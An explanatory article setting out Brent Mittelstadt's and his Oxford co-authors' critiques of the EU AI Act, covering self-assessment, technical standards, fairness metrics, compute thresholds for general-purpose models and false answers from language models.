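# Brent Mittelstadt's critiques of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

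## Mittelstadt's starting point and how the AI Act works

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the bloc's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024 and sets rules for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them, with heavier duties where a system could do more harm. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher and data ethicist at Oxford, and his co-authors argue that the law leaves its hardest ethical decisions to companies and private standards bodies, and gives the people affected too few means of challenge.

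Mittelstadt is Professor of Data Ethics and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he founded the Governance of Emerging Technologies research programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*. He also has a post at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Much of his work is joint, as the publication list in the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt* shows. He writes most often with Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the same Oxford institute, the computer scientist Chris Russell and the legal scholar Johann Laux. Wachter alone wrote the fullest critique of the finished Act, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that she presented in *The global implications of the limitations and loopholes* (Wachter, 2024).

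### The 2019 argument about principles

By 2019, before the AI Act, companies, governments and professional bodies had issued at least 84 statements of AI ethics. Many of them listed a few principles that closely resembled those of medical ethics. An expert group advising the European Commission, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The resemblance to medical ethics gave the lists some credibility. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading, because principles work in medicine through institutions that AI development lacks.

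Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patients' interests first. Developers in private companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, so parties with different goals compete over how to weigh public against commercial interests.

Medicine has also developed a detailed account of what a good doctor does by correcting its failures over a long history. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study and other abuses of research subjects in the United States. Software engineers have codes of ethics, but these are short and theoretical, and the engineers may never learn how their design choices affected people.

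The part of Mittelstadt's argument most relevant to the Act is about turning principles into practice. "Fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in different ways that lead to different requirements. To build a fair system, someone has to turn the principle into a norm and the norm into something an engineer can implement. Each step involves a new value judgement that needs its own justification, so agreement on the principle does not guarantee agreement on the requirement. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for this work, whereas AI developers, Mittelstadt wrote, specify the contested concepts "as they see fit".

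Lastly, programmers are less accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose a licence, whereas a programmer expelled from a professional association can go on programming. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis in which codes changed behaviour only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. These findings are decent evidence that voluntary codes do little by themselves, but weaker evidence of how well a binding law would work.

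Mittelstadt proposed remedies including independent ethical audits, more attention to business models than to the failings of individual engineers, and licences for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps beginning with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He also said the principles would have succeeded under a unified legal framework that gave developers clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data they process. The Act is a unified framework with legal sanctions, but it creates no fiduciary duties or licences for developers.

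### How the Act is built

The Act follows the EU's method for product safety, the New Legislative Framework, which also governs toys and machinery. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", standards bodies supply the technical detail, and manufacturers check their goods before selling them. Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe the core of the Act as a product-safety regime. So does Mittelstadt (2024) in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a handbook for national public bodies that combat discrimination. He also notes that the Act is unusual among product laws because its requirements cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

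By the count in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official web guide, there are four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2026. It came with the AI Omnibus, an amending package that also changed the Act's timetable.
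- High risk. A system falls here if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or if it serves a listed purpose in a field such as hiring, education or credit.
- Limited risk. Here the duties are mostly about openness: a chatbot's users, for instance, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal or no risk. The Act adds no specific requirements.

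Mittelstadt's handbook has three classes, because he treats the two lowest as one.

Most of the law concerns high-risk systems, and most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the EU market. Providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and records, give users adequate information, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers, such as banks or employers that use the system, have far lighter duties.

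Before selling a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. The provider does this alone in most of the listed fields, but in some cases an outside auditor, called a notified body, takes part.

The requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to make them usable. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the provider has to interpret the law itself and show that its interpretation is adequate, so Mittelstadt expects most companies to see the standards as the easiest way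 to comply.

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended use, but general-purpose models, such as large language models, have no single use, so legislators added separate rules for them during the negotiations. Providers of these models must document them and pass information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate and reduce large-scale dangers. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if the computation used to train it exceeds a set threshold.

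### A CV-screening tool, from design to CE mark

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants to help employers decide whom to interview. Mittelstadt uses such a tool as an example in the handbook, and the Commission lists CV-sorting software as high-risk.

The company begins by writing down the tool's intended purpose, which determines what counts as correct performance. It must then decide whether the tool is high-risk, since Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude from its own assessment that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk. Mittelstadt, citing Wachter, calls this a "significant enforcement loophole". The company cannot use this exemption, because it does not cover systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling.

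The company must then manage risks and, under Article 10, examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. In Mittelstadt's example, the tool has learned to associate career breaks with poor job performance, so it marks down people who took parental leave. It might shortlist, say, 30 per cent of applicants without a break and 22 per cent of those with one. The company must look for such a gap and take appropriate measures against it. But the Act does not define bias or set a threshold for an unacceptable gap, and Mittelstadt doubts that the standards will set one. He expects them to explain how to measure a disparity but leave the provider or deployer to decide whether it is acceptable. The translation problem of 2019 therefore recurs under the Act.

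The company tests its remedy, completes the technical documentation, writes instructions for employers and builds in a way for recruiters to overrule the ranking. It then carries out the conformity assessment, which for hiring tools is done by internal control. This means the company checks its own quality management and documentation against the requirements, without a notified body. If it has followed harmonised standards, it can rely on the presumption of conformity. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, enters the tool in a public database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. For software, the mark can be digital.

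So an employer can buy the tool before anyone outside the provider has examined it. Mittelstadt calls self-assessment "a weaker form of oversight" than a check by a third party or a regulator. The Act relies instead on control after sale. The provider must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which can demand corrections or take the product off the market. Most private employers do not have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. That duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that check creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

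### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The Commission reasoned that if the law removed unacceptable risks, people would have grounds to trust AI and would use it more. In its 2020 White Paper on AI it named lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", and in its 2021 proposal it aimed both to promote the technology and to contain its dangers. In its web guide the Commission also raises a concern for individuals, since a rejected job applicant can hardly tell whether they were treated unfairly when nobody can find out why a system reached its decision.

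Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) examined this reasoning in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, while the law was still a draft. The draft banned practices with "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and offered the conformity assessment as the way to ensure trustworthiness. Based on this wording, they argue that the Commission had in effect made "trustworthy" mean "of acceptable risk".

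Someone has to decide which risks are acceptable, and that is a value judgement. The draft Act left this judgement mainly to developers, on the grounds that they know the technology best. It gave no defined role to the people subject to a system's decisions, although the Commission hoped to win their trust. Laux and his co-authors call this model paternalistic and contrast it with a participatory one, in which laypeople help assess risks. The final Act still requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but names no one to judge it other than the provider, who runs the risk-management process.

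Their other objection is that an institution or system earns trustworthiness over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so a label applied before sale cannot establish it. This is convincing as a criticism of the conformity assessment, but less so of the law as a whole, because the draft already provided for monitoring after sale and the final Act describes risk management as a continuous process over a system's lifetime.

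The authors reviewed research on AI in the public sector to see what is known about trust. They searched two databases in April 2022 and found 541 distinct papers, which they narrowed to 71 and then to the 22 that dealt most directly with citizens' trust in institutions. Thirteen of these were normative papers about what ought to make AI trustworthy, and nine were empirical. The normative papers tended to favour public accountability and participation. The empirical findings were much harder to sum up. In one study, people gave more weight to an algorithm's forecasts than to those of human experts. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic court. Japanese respondents trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste, although neither use was high-risk under the draft AI Act.

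Several studies found that people trust a system more when a human stays involved. Laux and colleagues worry that a provider could therefore gain trust by adding a human overseer who has no real influence on the outcome. They also worry that notified bodies, which charge the providers they assess, may soften their judgement to win repeat business.

None of the empirical studies in the sample had participants from the EU, and the authors warn that the results do not generalise. The review therefore shows that the Commission had little evidence for its theory of trust, but it does not establish whether the theory is false. Its findings also do not apply directly to a private employer's CV tool, although the question of who judges acceptable risk still arises because the tool is subject to the same legal requirement.

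### Three points in dispute

Mittelstadt wants more regulation of AI. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to "rush to regulate" AI, saying that nobody yet understood it. Mittelstadt replied in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) that this view was "overly bleak" and ignored years of research. In the handbook he urges equality bodies to make full use of their access to documentation and testing under the Act. His complaint is about who fills the gaps in the law. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) he said industry dominates standards committees so heavily that the process feels close to self-regulation, though technically it is not. He said regulators had kicked the can down the road by leaving these committees to define bias and a good explanation, which the committees found just as hard. He had also used the image of kicking the can in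 2019, about ethical principles.

The dispute has three main parts: whether providers and standards bodies should make the value judgements that the Act leaves open, whether the rules for general-purpose models cover the harms those models cause, and whether a person wronged by an AI system can obtain an explanation, a hearing or compensation. The Oxford authors find the law too weak on all three, though not all of them signed every argument. Some other academics share their doubts about the law's design. Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, whose work Gauci (2025) discusses in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, argue that the EU speaks of rights while practising risk management.

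Supporters of the Act mostly defend it as a whole. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation"; she advised on it from its earliest stages, so she knows it well and has a stake in it. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, urged governments to approve the final text, though it called the text "not perfect". Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, think it could become a global benchmark if authorities enforce it well. Someone who holds any of these positions can still accept many of the Oxford authors' specific criticisms.

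Others find the Act too burdensome and want it loosened. Mittelstadt said in the podcast that pressure to be "pro-innovation", in Europe as well as the United States, was among the biggest challenges regulators faced. The AI Omnibus is part of a Commission effort to simplify the Act. The two sides disagree most over self-assessment. The Oxford authors consider it a weakness in the law, but requiring an outside audit of every high-risk system would raise companies' costs and delay their products.

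## Self-assessment and technical standards

Before selling a system in one of the Act's listed fields, such as hiring or education, a provider may decide for itself whether the system is high-risk under Article 6(3) and, in most cases, assess whether it meets the Act's requirements under Article 43. Wachter (2024) criticises both arrangements at length in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*. Mittelstadt makes both criticisms more briefly in his handbook.

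### How providers assess themselves

The Commission's 2021 draft treated every system built for a listed field as high-risk. Parliament and the Council added the Article 6(3) exemption during the negotiations, although Parliament's own legal office had criticised it. A provider can use the exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work.

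These categories leave a lot to interpretation. Suppose a company sells universities a tool that summarises applicants' files for the admissions panel. The company could call this preparatory work as long as the tool does not evaluate the applicants, because the exemption never covers profiling. But an applicant might lose a place because the summary left out a detail. The company decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons, registers the tool in the EU database and can then start selling it immediately. The public can see the database entry but not the reasons, which only national authorities can request. Wachter doubts that authorities will have the time or resources to check many of these assessments, and would have preferred that the intended use alone determine whether a tool is high-risk.

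Under Article 80, authorities must evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think its provider has misclassified it, and they can fine a provider that did so to escape the rules. But a misclassified system can go unevaluated if nobody has a reason to suspect it.

Wachter objects to Article 43 because of how self-certification combines with the standards. Industry representatives make up most of the working groups that write the standards, while civil society organisations are only observers, with no vote and no guaranteed chance to speak. A provider is then presumed to conform to the Act based on its own check that it has followed the standards. Wachter writes that companies can "testify to compliance with rules they have written for themselves". This describes the industry more fairly than it does each company, since a small provider may have had no part in writing the standards.

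### Three options for the standards bodies

If a harmonised standard is vague, a company can make its own ethical choices and still count as compliant. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) discussed this problem in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, written while the law was still a draft. They call a choice between contested readings of a value, or between competing interests, a "hard normative question". One example is how much worse a hiring tool may treat one group than another. They identify three ways CEN and CENELEC could deal with such questions.

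The standards bodies could answer the questions themselves. A standard might, for instance, allow the shortlisting rates of two groups to differ by at most five percentage points. Mittelstadt and his co-authors advise against this because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies in which industry has great influence and the public hardly takes part. To make such decisions legitimately, the bodies would have to consult far more widely, work in the open and respond to the interests of every group affected.

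Even then they might not agree. The Commission's 52-member expert group on AI spent nine months on its ethics guidelines without agreeing on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the EU should never allow. Setting a limit would also be hard in practice, because the right one depends on the job, the applicants and what is at stake, whereas a standard has to cover many products at once.

Alternatively, the standards bodies could track consensus, borrowing norms from sources with more democratic authority, such as national laws and human rights treaties. Laux and colleagues expect them to do this because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has usually worked this way.

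Their historical example is ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility. ISO's consumer policy committee wanted a standard against which auditors could certify organisations. A broader advisory group, with members from business, labour, environmental groups, United Nations bodies and developing countries, recommended guidance only and told ISO that setting social obligations was a job for governments. ISO followed the advice, so organisations cannot be certified as complying with ISO 26000.

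The drafters also had difficulty borrowing from the law. They wanted to include the precautionary principle, which holds roughly that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm, but states disagreed about whether it should take account of cost. Some governments feared that their experts' conduct in the drafting could count as state practice and so help create international law. Formally independent experts began to defend their governments' positions, and the final text mostly kept to principles that were already well accepted.

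The advisory group with the wider membership was the one that opposed a certifiable standard, which is awkward for the Oxford researchers. Wachter wants a more diverse set of people to write the AI standards. That would make the decisions more legitimate but might also make them vaguer.

Laux and colleagues then examined five ISO documents on AI. In its report on bias, ISO describes ways to measure and reduce it but declines to define fairness, because the meaning depends so much on context. In its report on trustworthiness, ISO advises that a system should do no worse than the humans it replaces, without specifying whether that refers to speed, accuracy or reliability. Its overview of ethical concerns lists virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology as frameworks an organisation could consider. ISO also advises, in its guidance on governance, that AI should "not exacerbate" the harm of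 decisions such as refusing a loan.

These four documents are fairly weak evidence about the future European standards. Three are technical reports, which are meant to inform, so one would not expect them to contain thresholds. The fourth, ISO/IEC 42001, is better evidence because organisations can be certified against it. It requires them to record where their data came from, how people labelled it and what biases it may have, but each organisation sets its own requirements for data quality. Still, ISO did not write it under an EU mandate, and CEN and CENELEC could choose differently.

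If technical standards do not define fairness, Mittelstadt and his co-authors expect certificates to suggest a consensus that does not exist. Providers and users would have to decide what fairness means in each case, and the staff who operate a system might be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

The authors therefore recommend "ethical disclosure by default". The standards would leave the ethical threshold open but fix the minimum evidence that every provider must produce. For the CV-screening tool, this could include:

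- results of bias tests, using several measures of fairness, and a record of any attempt to remove bias
- explanations of how the tool works overall and of how it reached particular rankings
- standard documentation of the model and its training data
- impact assessments
- records of the ethical choices the provider made, such as why it picked one model over another, and of how it made them.

Employers, applicants, civil society organisations acting for them, lawyers, courts and regulators could then request this material. Each standard would specify who is entitled to what. This goes beyond the reporting duties in the Act, under which the conformity assessment stays private. However, the proposal is unclear about whether people would have to ask for the documents. It refers to public disclosure by default, but also to people being empowered to request documents. The difference matters because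 a rejected applicant is unlikely to request a bias test they have never heard of. Wachter is more definite in her own essay, where she wants providers to publish a summary of their test results for the people affected.

### Fairness as a worked case

The proposal extends earlier work on discrimination law. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that European judges decide case by case what counts as discrimination and rarely set numerical limits, so a programmer cannot simply write the legal test into software. They wanted courts to receive a standard set of statistics in every case about automated decisions. They said this would make for "consistent procedures for assessment, but not judicial interpretation", in a passage that Laux and colleagues quote.

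The statistic they proposed is called conditional demographic disparity. Suppose 1,000 people without a career break and 200 people with one apply through the CV tool, which shortlists 300 of the first group (30 per cent) and 44 of the second (22 per cent). Applicants with a break are then about 13 per cent of those shortlisted but 18 per cent of those rejected, which is a disparity. The statistic is "conditional" because it repeats the comparison among similar applicants, such as those applying for the same kind of job. If the gap disappears, people with career breaks may have applied more often for jobs with fiercer competition. The judge decides whether that explanation justifies the gap.

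Many other measures could hide the problem. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by the same three authors, concluded that 13 of 20 popular fairness metrics fall short of EU non-discrimination law, a result Wachter repeats in her essay. Many metrics compare a system's error rates across groups, where an "error" is a departure from the decisions recorded in the data. Suppose managers used to accept 40 of every 100 applicants without a career break and 20 of every 100 equally able applicants with one. A tool that copied those decisions perfectly would make no errors for either group, so it would pass a test of equal error rates even though applicants with a break would be half as likely to be accepted.

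Another reason, according to Wachter, is that researchers developed most of these tests in the United States, where discrimination law is quite different. A company could therefore follow the best technical practice and break EU law without knowing it. The count of 13 depends on the paper's interpretation of the law, not on court rulings on each metric. But it is a good argument against a standard that only lists the available metrics and lets the provider pick one.

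Even a suitable metric can do damage if engineers treat equality as the only goal. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell showed that common methods of enforcing fairness between groups often work by "levelling down", that is by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The harm is easiest to see in medicine. Take two groups of 1,000 cancer patients and a system that detects 90 per cent of cancers in group A and 70 per cent in group B:

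| | Detected in A | Detected in B | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 100 + 300 = 400 |
| Equalised at 70% | 70% | 70% | none | 300 + 300 = 600 |
| Group B improved to 80% | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 100 + 200 = 300 |

The equalised system has the smallest gap of the three, but it misses 200 more cancers than the original and helps nobody. The system in the last row misses the fewest cancers, although it would fail a test of strict equality.

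Mittelstadt and his colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, which means setting a minimum level of performance for every group. This avoids the perverse result in the table, but someone still has to decide whether the minimum should be 80 or 85 per cent and how much to spend on reaching it. The objection also matters less for hiring. If an employer has ten interview places, any place that one group loses goes to the other.

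### Who decides after disclosure

Ethical disclosure by default works only if someone can use the information. A small firm may buy a CV tool because it has no recruitment department, so it might have nobody who can interpret the several, possibly conflicting, fairness measures it would receive. It also wants to hire quickly and cheaply, so its choice of threshold is hardly more legitimate than the provider's. Laux and colleagues count organisations that use AI among the local decision-makers, alongside regulators and courts, but do not explain whose view should prevail. Their warning about blame also applies, since a provider could point out that the employer had seen the test results.

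The best answer to this objection is that someone has to make the choice anyway, and without disclosure the provider makes it in private. Once the results exist, an equality body, civil society group or court can use them even if the employer cannot. The proposal is therefore convincing where such an institution is ready to act, but if only the employer reads the documents, disclosure mostly shifts the hard choice to someone less able to make it.

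Wachter seems to want more than disclosure. In her essay she recommends that the harmonised standards contain clear normative and technical thresholds, with concrete guidance on bias, explainability and performance. This is hard to reconcile with the joint paper, in which she, Laux and Mittelstadt say that standards bodies lack the legitimacy to set such requirements. She also proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that the law would presume a system biased until its provider showed otherwise by publishing test results and the steps it took against bias.

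### The standards and the Omnibus in late 2026

It is too early to tell which option CEN and CENELEC will choose, because most of the standards do not exist yet. The two bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard that month and were still developing the rest. The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so one would not expect it to set a limit on unfair outcomes.

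The delay was one reason the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the readiness of the standards and other support. Legislators replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

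The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the Omnibus, postpones the requirements for systems in the listed fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Companies now know when the rules begin, but these dates hold even if the standards are late again, and companies would then have to interpret the requirements themselves.

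There is also an exception for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool launched in 2027 could therefore avoid the conformity assessment for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Providers who update their software often will benefit less.

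The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt under Article 6(3), which would have removed the only public record of these decisions. The attempt failed, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and providers must still register the systems, though with less information. The legislators called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which is close to Wachter's concern, but they kept the exemption.

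Another change makes bias easier to measure. To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic or religious group, a company may need to know which people belong to that group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. An employer could then test the CV tool on its own applicants instead of relying entirely on the provider's tests.

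### Self-assessment or outside audits

Wachter wants independent third parties to carry out the conformity assessments. She also wants external audits of high-risk systems, modeled on the Digital Services Act. That EU law requires very large online platforms to pay for independent audits and give vetted researchers access to their data. Defenders of self-assessment have several good replies.

Providers know their systems best. They chose the data, ran the tests and can see how each update changes the results. An outside auditor would start with the provider's own documents and might take months to understand the system as well. If the software changes often, an audit before sale could also soon be out of date. These are strong reasons for providers to do the testing, but weaker reasons for them to decide how much disparity is acceptable, because that decision does not depend on technical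 knowledge alone.

EU product law has also relied on manufacturers' own checks for decades. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that observers have praised the system for overcoming member states' habit of using standards to favour their own industries. But it works best where a standard can specify a measurable limit, such as how much lead a toy may contain. No comparable limit exists for fairness, so a manufacturer's own assessment of it is less reliable.

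Even for AI in regulated products, the Omnibus makes clear that a manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards instead of a third-party assessment where the product law allows it. Wachter, however, describes third-party assessment as the rule for such products.

Outside assessors are also in short supply. Only bodies designated by national authorities may assess AI systems under the Act, and the legislators cited the slow creation of national assessment frameworks as a reason for the Omnibus. They also had to let bodies already approved under other product laws assess some high-risk AI for 18 months. If every CV tool and exam-marking system had needed a certificate in 2026, many providers would probably have had to wait, and such delays are hardest on small companies.

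Some critics think the Act already asks too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. The legislators accepted that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, but blamed late standards and late national preparations. That explanation supports delay and clearer guidance more than it supports weaker duties. However, compulsory audits would add to the burden even for companies whose own checks were sound.

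The EU could introduce third-party assessment gradually. Article 43(6) of the Act allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies in listed fields that now rely on self-assessment, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission could start with hiring, for example, and wait in fields with few assessors. Wachter points to the Commission's power to change the procedures in her recommendations, although she wrongly writes elsewhere that the Act contains no way of making third-party assessment compulsory later.

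An auditor would also need agreed limits to audit against. If the standards set no limit on disparity, an auditor could confirm that the CV tool's provider had measured the gap between 30 and 22 per cent and recorded it properly, but would have no agreed basis for calling eight percentage points too much.

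## General-purpose AI models

The Act has a separate, two-tier set of rules for general-purpose models, which applies to the companies that train the models. These companies cannot foresee whether a language model will be used in a CV tool, a tax adviser or a homework helper.

### The two tiers

All providers of these models must document the model's training, testing and energy consumption, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, counted 25 requirements across both tiers in August 2024. Most were disclosures to governments or other companies, and only the training-data summary had to be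 public.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the adjustments. Two examples fall on either side of the line:

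- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, which is almost four times the threshold.

These are roughly the figures for two of Meta's models, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. A provider whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its test results or number of users, for example.

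In 2024 Wachter thought the threshold probably covered only GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, and she listed Anthropic's Claude among the models outside it. Bommasani and colleagues counted eight models above the threshold that August, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Developers rarely publish their models' training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. But GPT-4 was already above the threshold in 2023, so the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly are too.

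### Computation as a measure of danger

Wachter objects that many of the risks the Act calls systemic, such as harmful bias and the spread of false content, occur in models of every size. Aleph Alpha, a German company whose model was below the Act's threshold, had to deal with racist and sexist outputs as larger companies did.

She also expected smaller models to rival GPT-4 as engineers learned to train them more efficiently, and they soon did. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, matched GPT-4's successor GPT-4o on many benchmarks. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, based on 37 billion parameters used for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. A model that generates video can also use a lot of computation without being more dangerous than one that writes text. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below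 it.

The best defence of the threshold is that it works as a first filter. Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that providers know whether they have exceeded it. They know this before release, without anyone having to agree first on how to measure danger. The Stanford group behind the count of eight models had proposed sorting models by market impact instead, but a new model has no users by which to judge that impact. Wachter would lower the threshold and add the number of end users as a criterion, which would help with harms that depend on how many people use a model. Computation is better suited to dangers that tend to grow with a model's abilities, such as help with cyberattacks.

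Wachter also asks whose training computation counts in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate the output of a large one. This question is harder to answer because the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, include the computation used to generate synthetic data but do not mention the training of the model that generates it.

If a 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model then trains on them, the two steps take about 8 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^22 operations. Their total is less than a tenth of the threshold, but including the large model's own training would raise it to almost four times the threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model if it became aware of it.

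### Models, applications and uses

The Act distinguishes a model such as GPT-4 from an application such as ChatGPT. Wachter complains that applications may be just as risky as models but carry far fewer duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to mark the output as artificial. This is a fair criticism of the rules for general chatbots, but a company that builds a CV-screening tool on a language model has all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

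She also objects that the rules rely on disclosure. She compares this to authorities finding lead in a village well and, instead of cleaning it, warning households and leaving them to install filters. A model's provider must document the model's performance and report its energy use, but does not have to reach a particular level of performance or use less energy. The comparison works well for defects that only the provider can fix, since a small company can rarely retrain a model it has licensed. It fits bias less well, because bias, unlike lead, has no single safe limit, and what is acceptable depends on the use.

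The main argument for regulating applications rather than models is that a model's risks depend on how it is used. In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy tried to remove most of the rules on general-purpose models and threatened to vote against the whole Act. According to Wachter, Aleph Alpha and the French company Mistral AI had lobbied for this, and the governments argued that the rules would hold back European competitors to American companies. She blames the campaign for weakening the law.

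In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg make a more principled version of the argument. The same model can write a birthday poem or give mental health advice, and the second use is far more dangerous. They conclude that a model's provider generally cannot be liable for risks that arise only from a customer's application, unless the provider failed, for example, to warn of known limitations.

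They still want the provider to test the basic model on standard benchmarks, and the company that adapts the model to test it again in its intended setting. Placing all the duties on users would be hard to defend, because users did not choose the training data and cannot inspect it. The provider can also foresee some dangers in any setting, such as the disinformation and malware that Teichmann mentions.

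### Careless speech

Mittelstadt's work on language models is mostly about false answers. *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains that these models learn to predict likely text and that human raters then reward answers they find useful. Neither process requires the answer to be true. Mittelstadt and his co-authors worry more about small errors in a confident tone, which even experts can miss, than about obvious inventions.

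They therefore advise scientists to supply the facts themselves and ask the model only to change their form, an approach they call "zero-shot translation". For example, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it wrongly stated that companies need explicit consent to process personal data. When they supplied a list of facts adapted from the British regulator's guidance and asked for a summary, the model correctly described consent as one of several legal grounds.

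This was an illustration with an old model, so it does not show how often the method works. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still occur. The method also protects only users who already have reliable facts, and many people ask a chatbot because they lack those facts.

A year later, the same three researchers turned from users to providers in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024), with Mittelstadt and Wachter as joint first authors. The researchers define "careless speech" as an answer to a factual question that a user would reasonably take as authoritative but that has at least one of several defects. It may contain an error, rely on one school of thought, omit vital context, give no sign of uncertainty, cite no sources, cite sources that do not support it, or summarise its sources wrongly. Unlike disinformation,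 it involves no intention to deceive.

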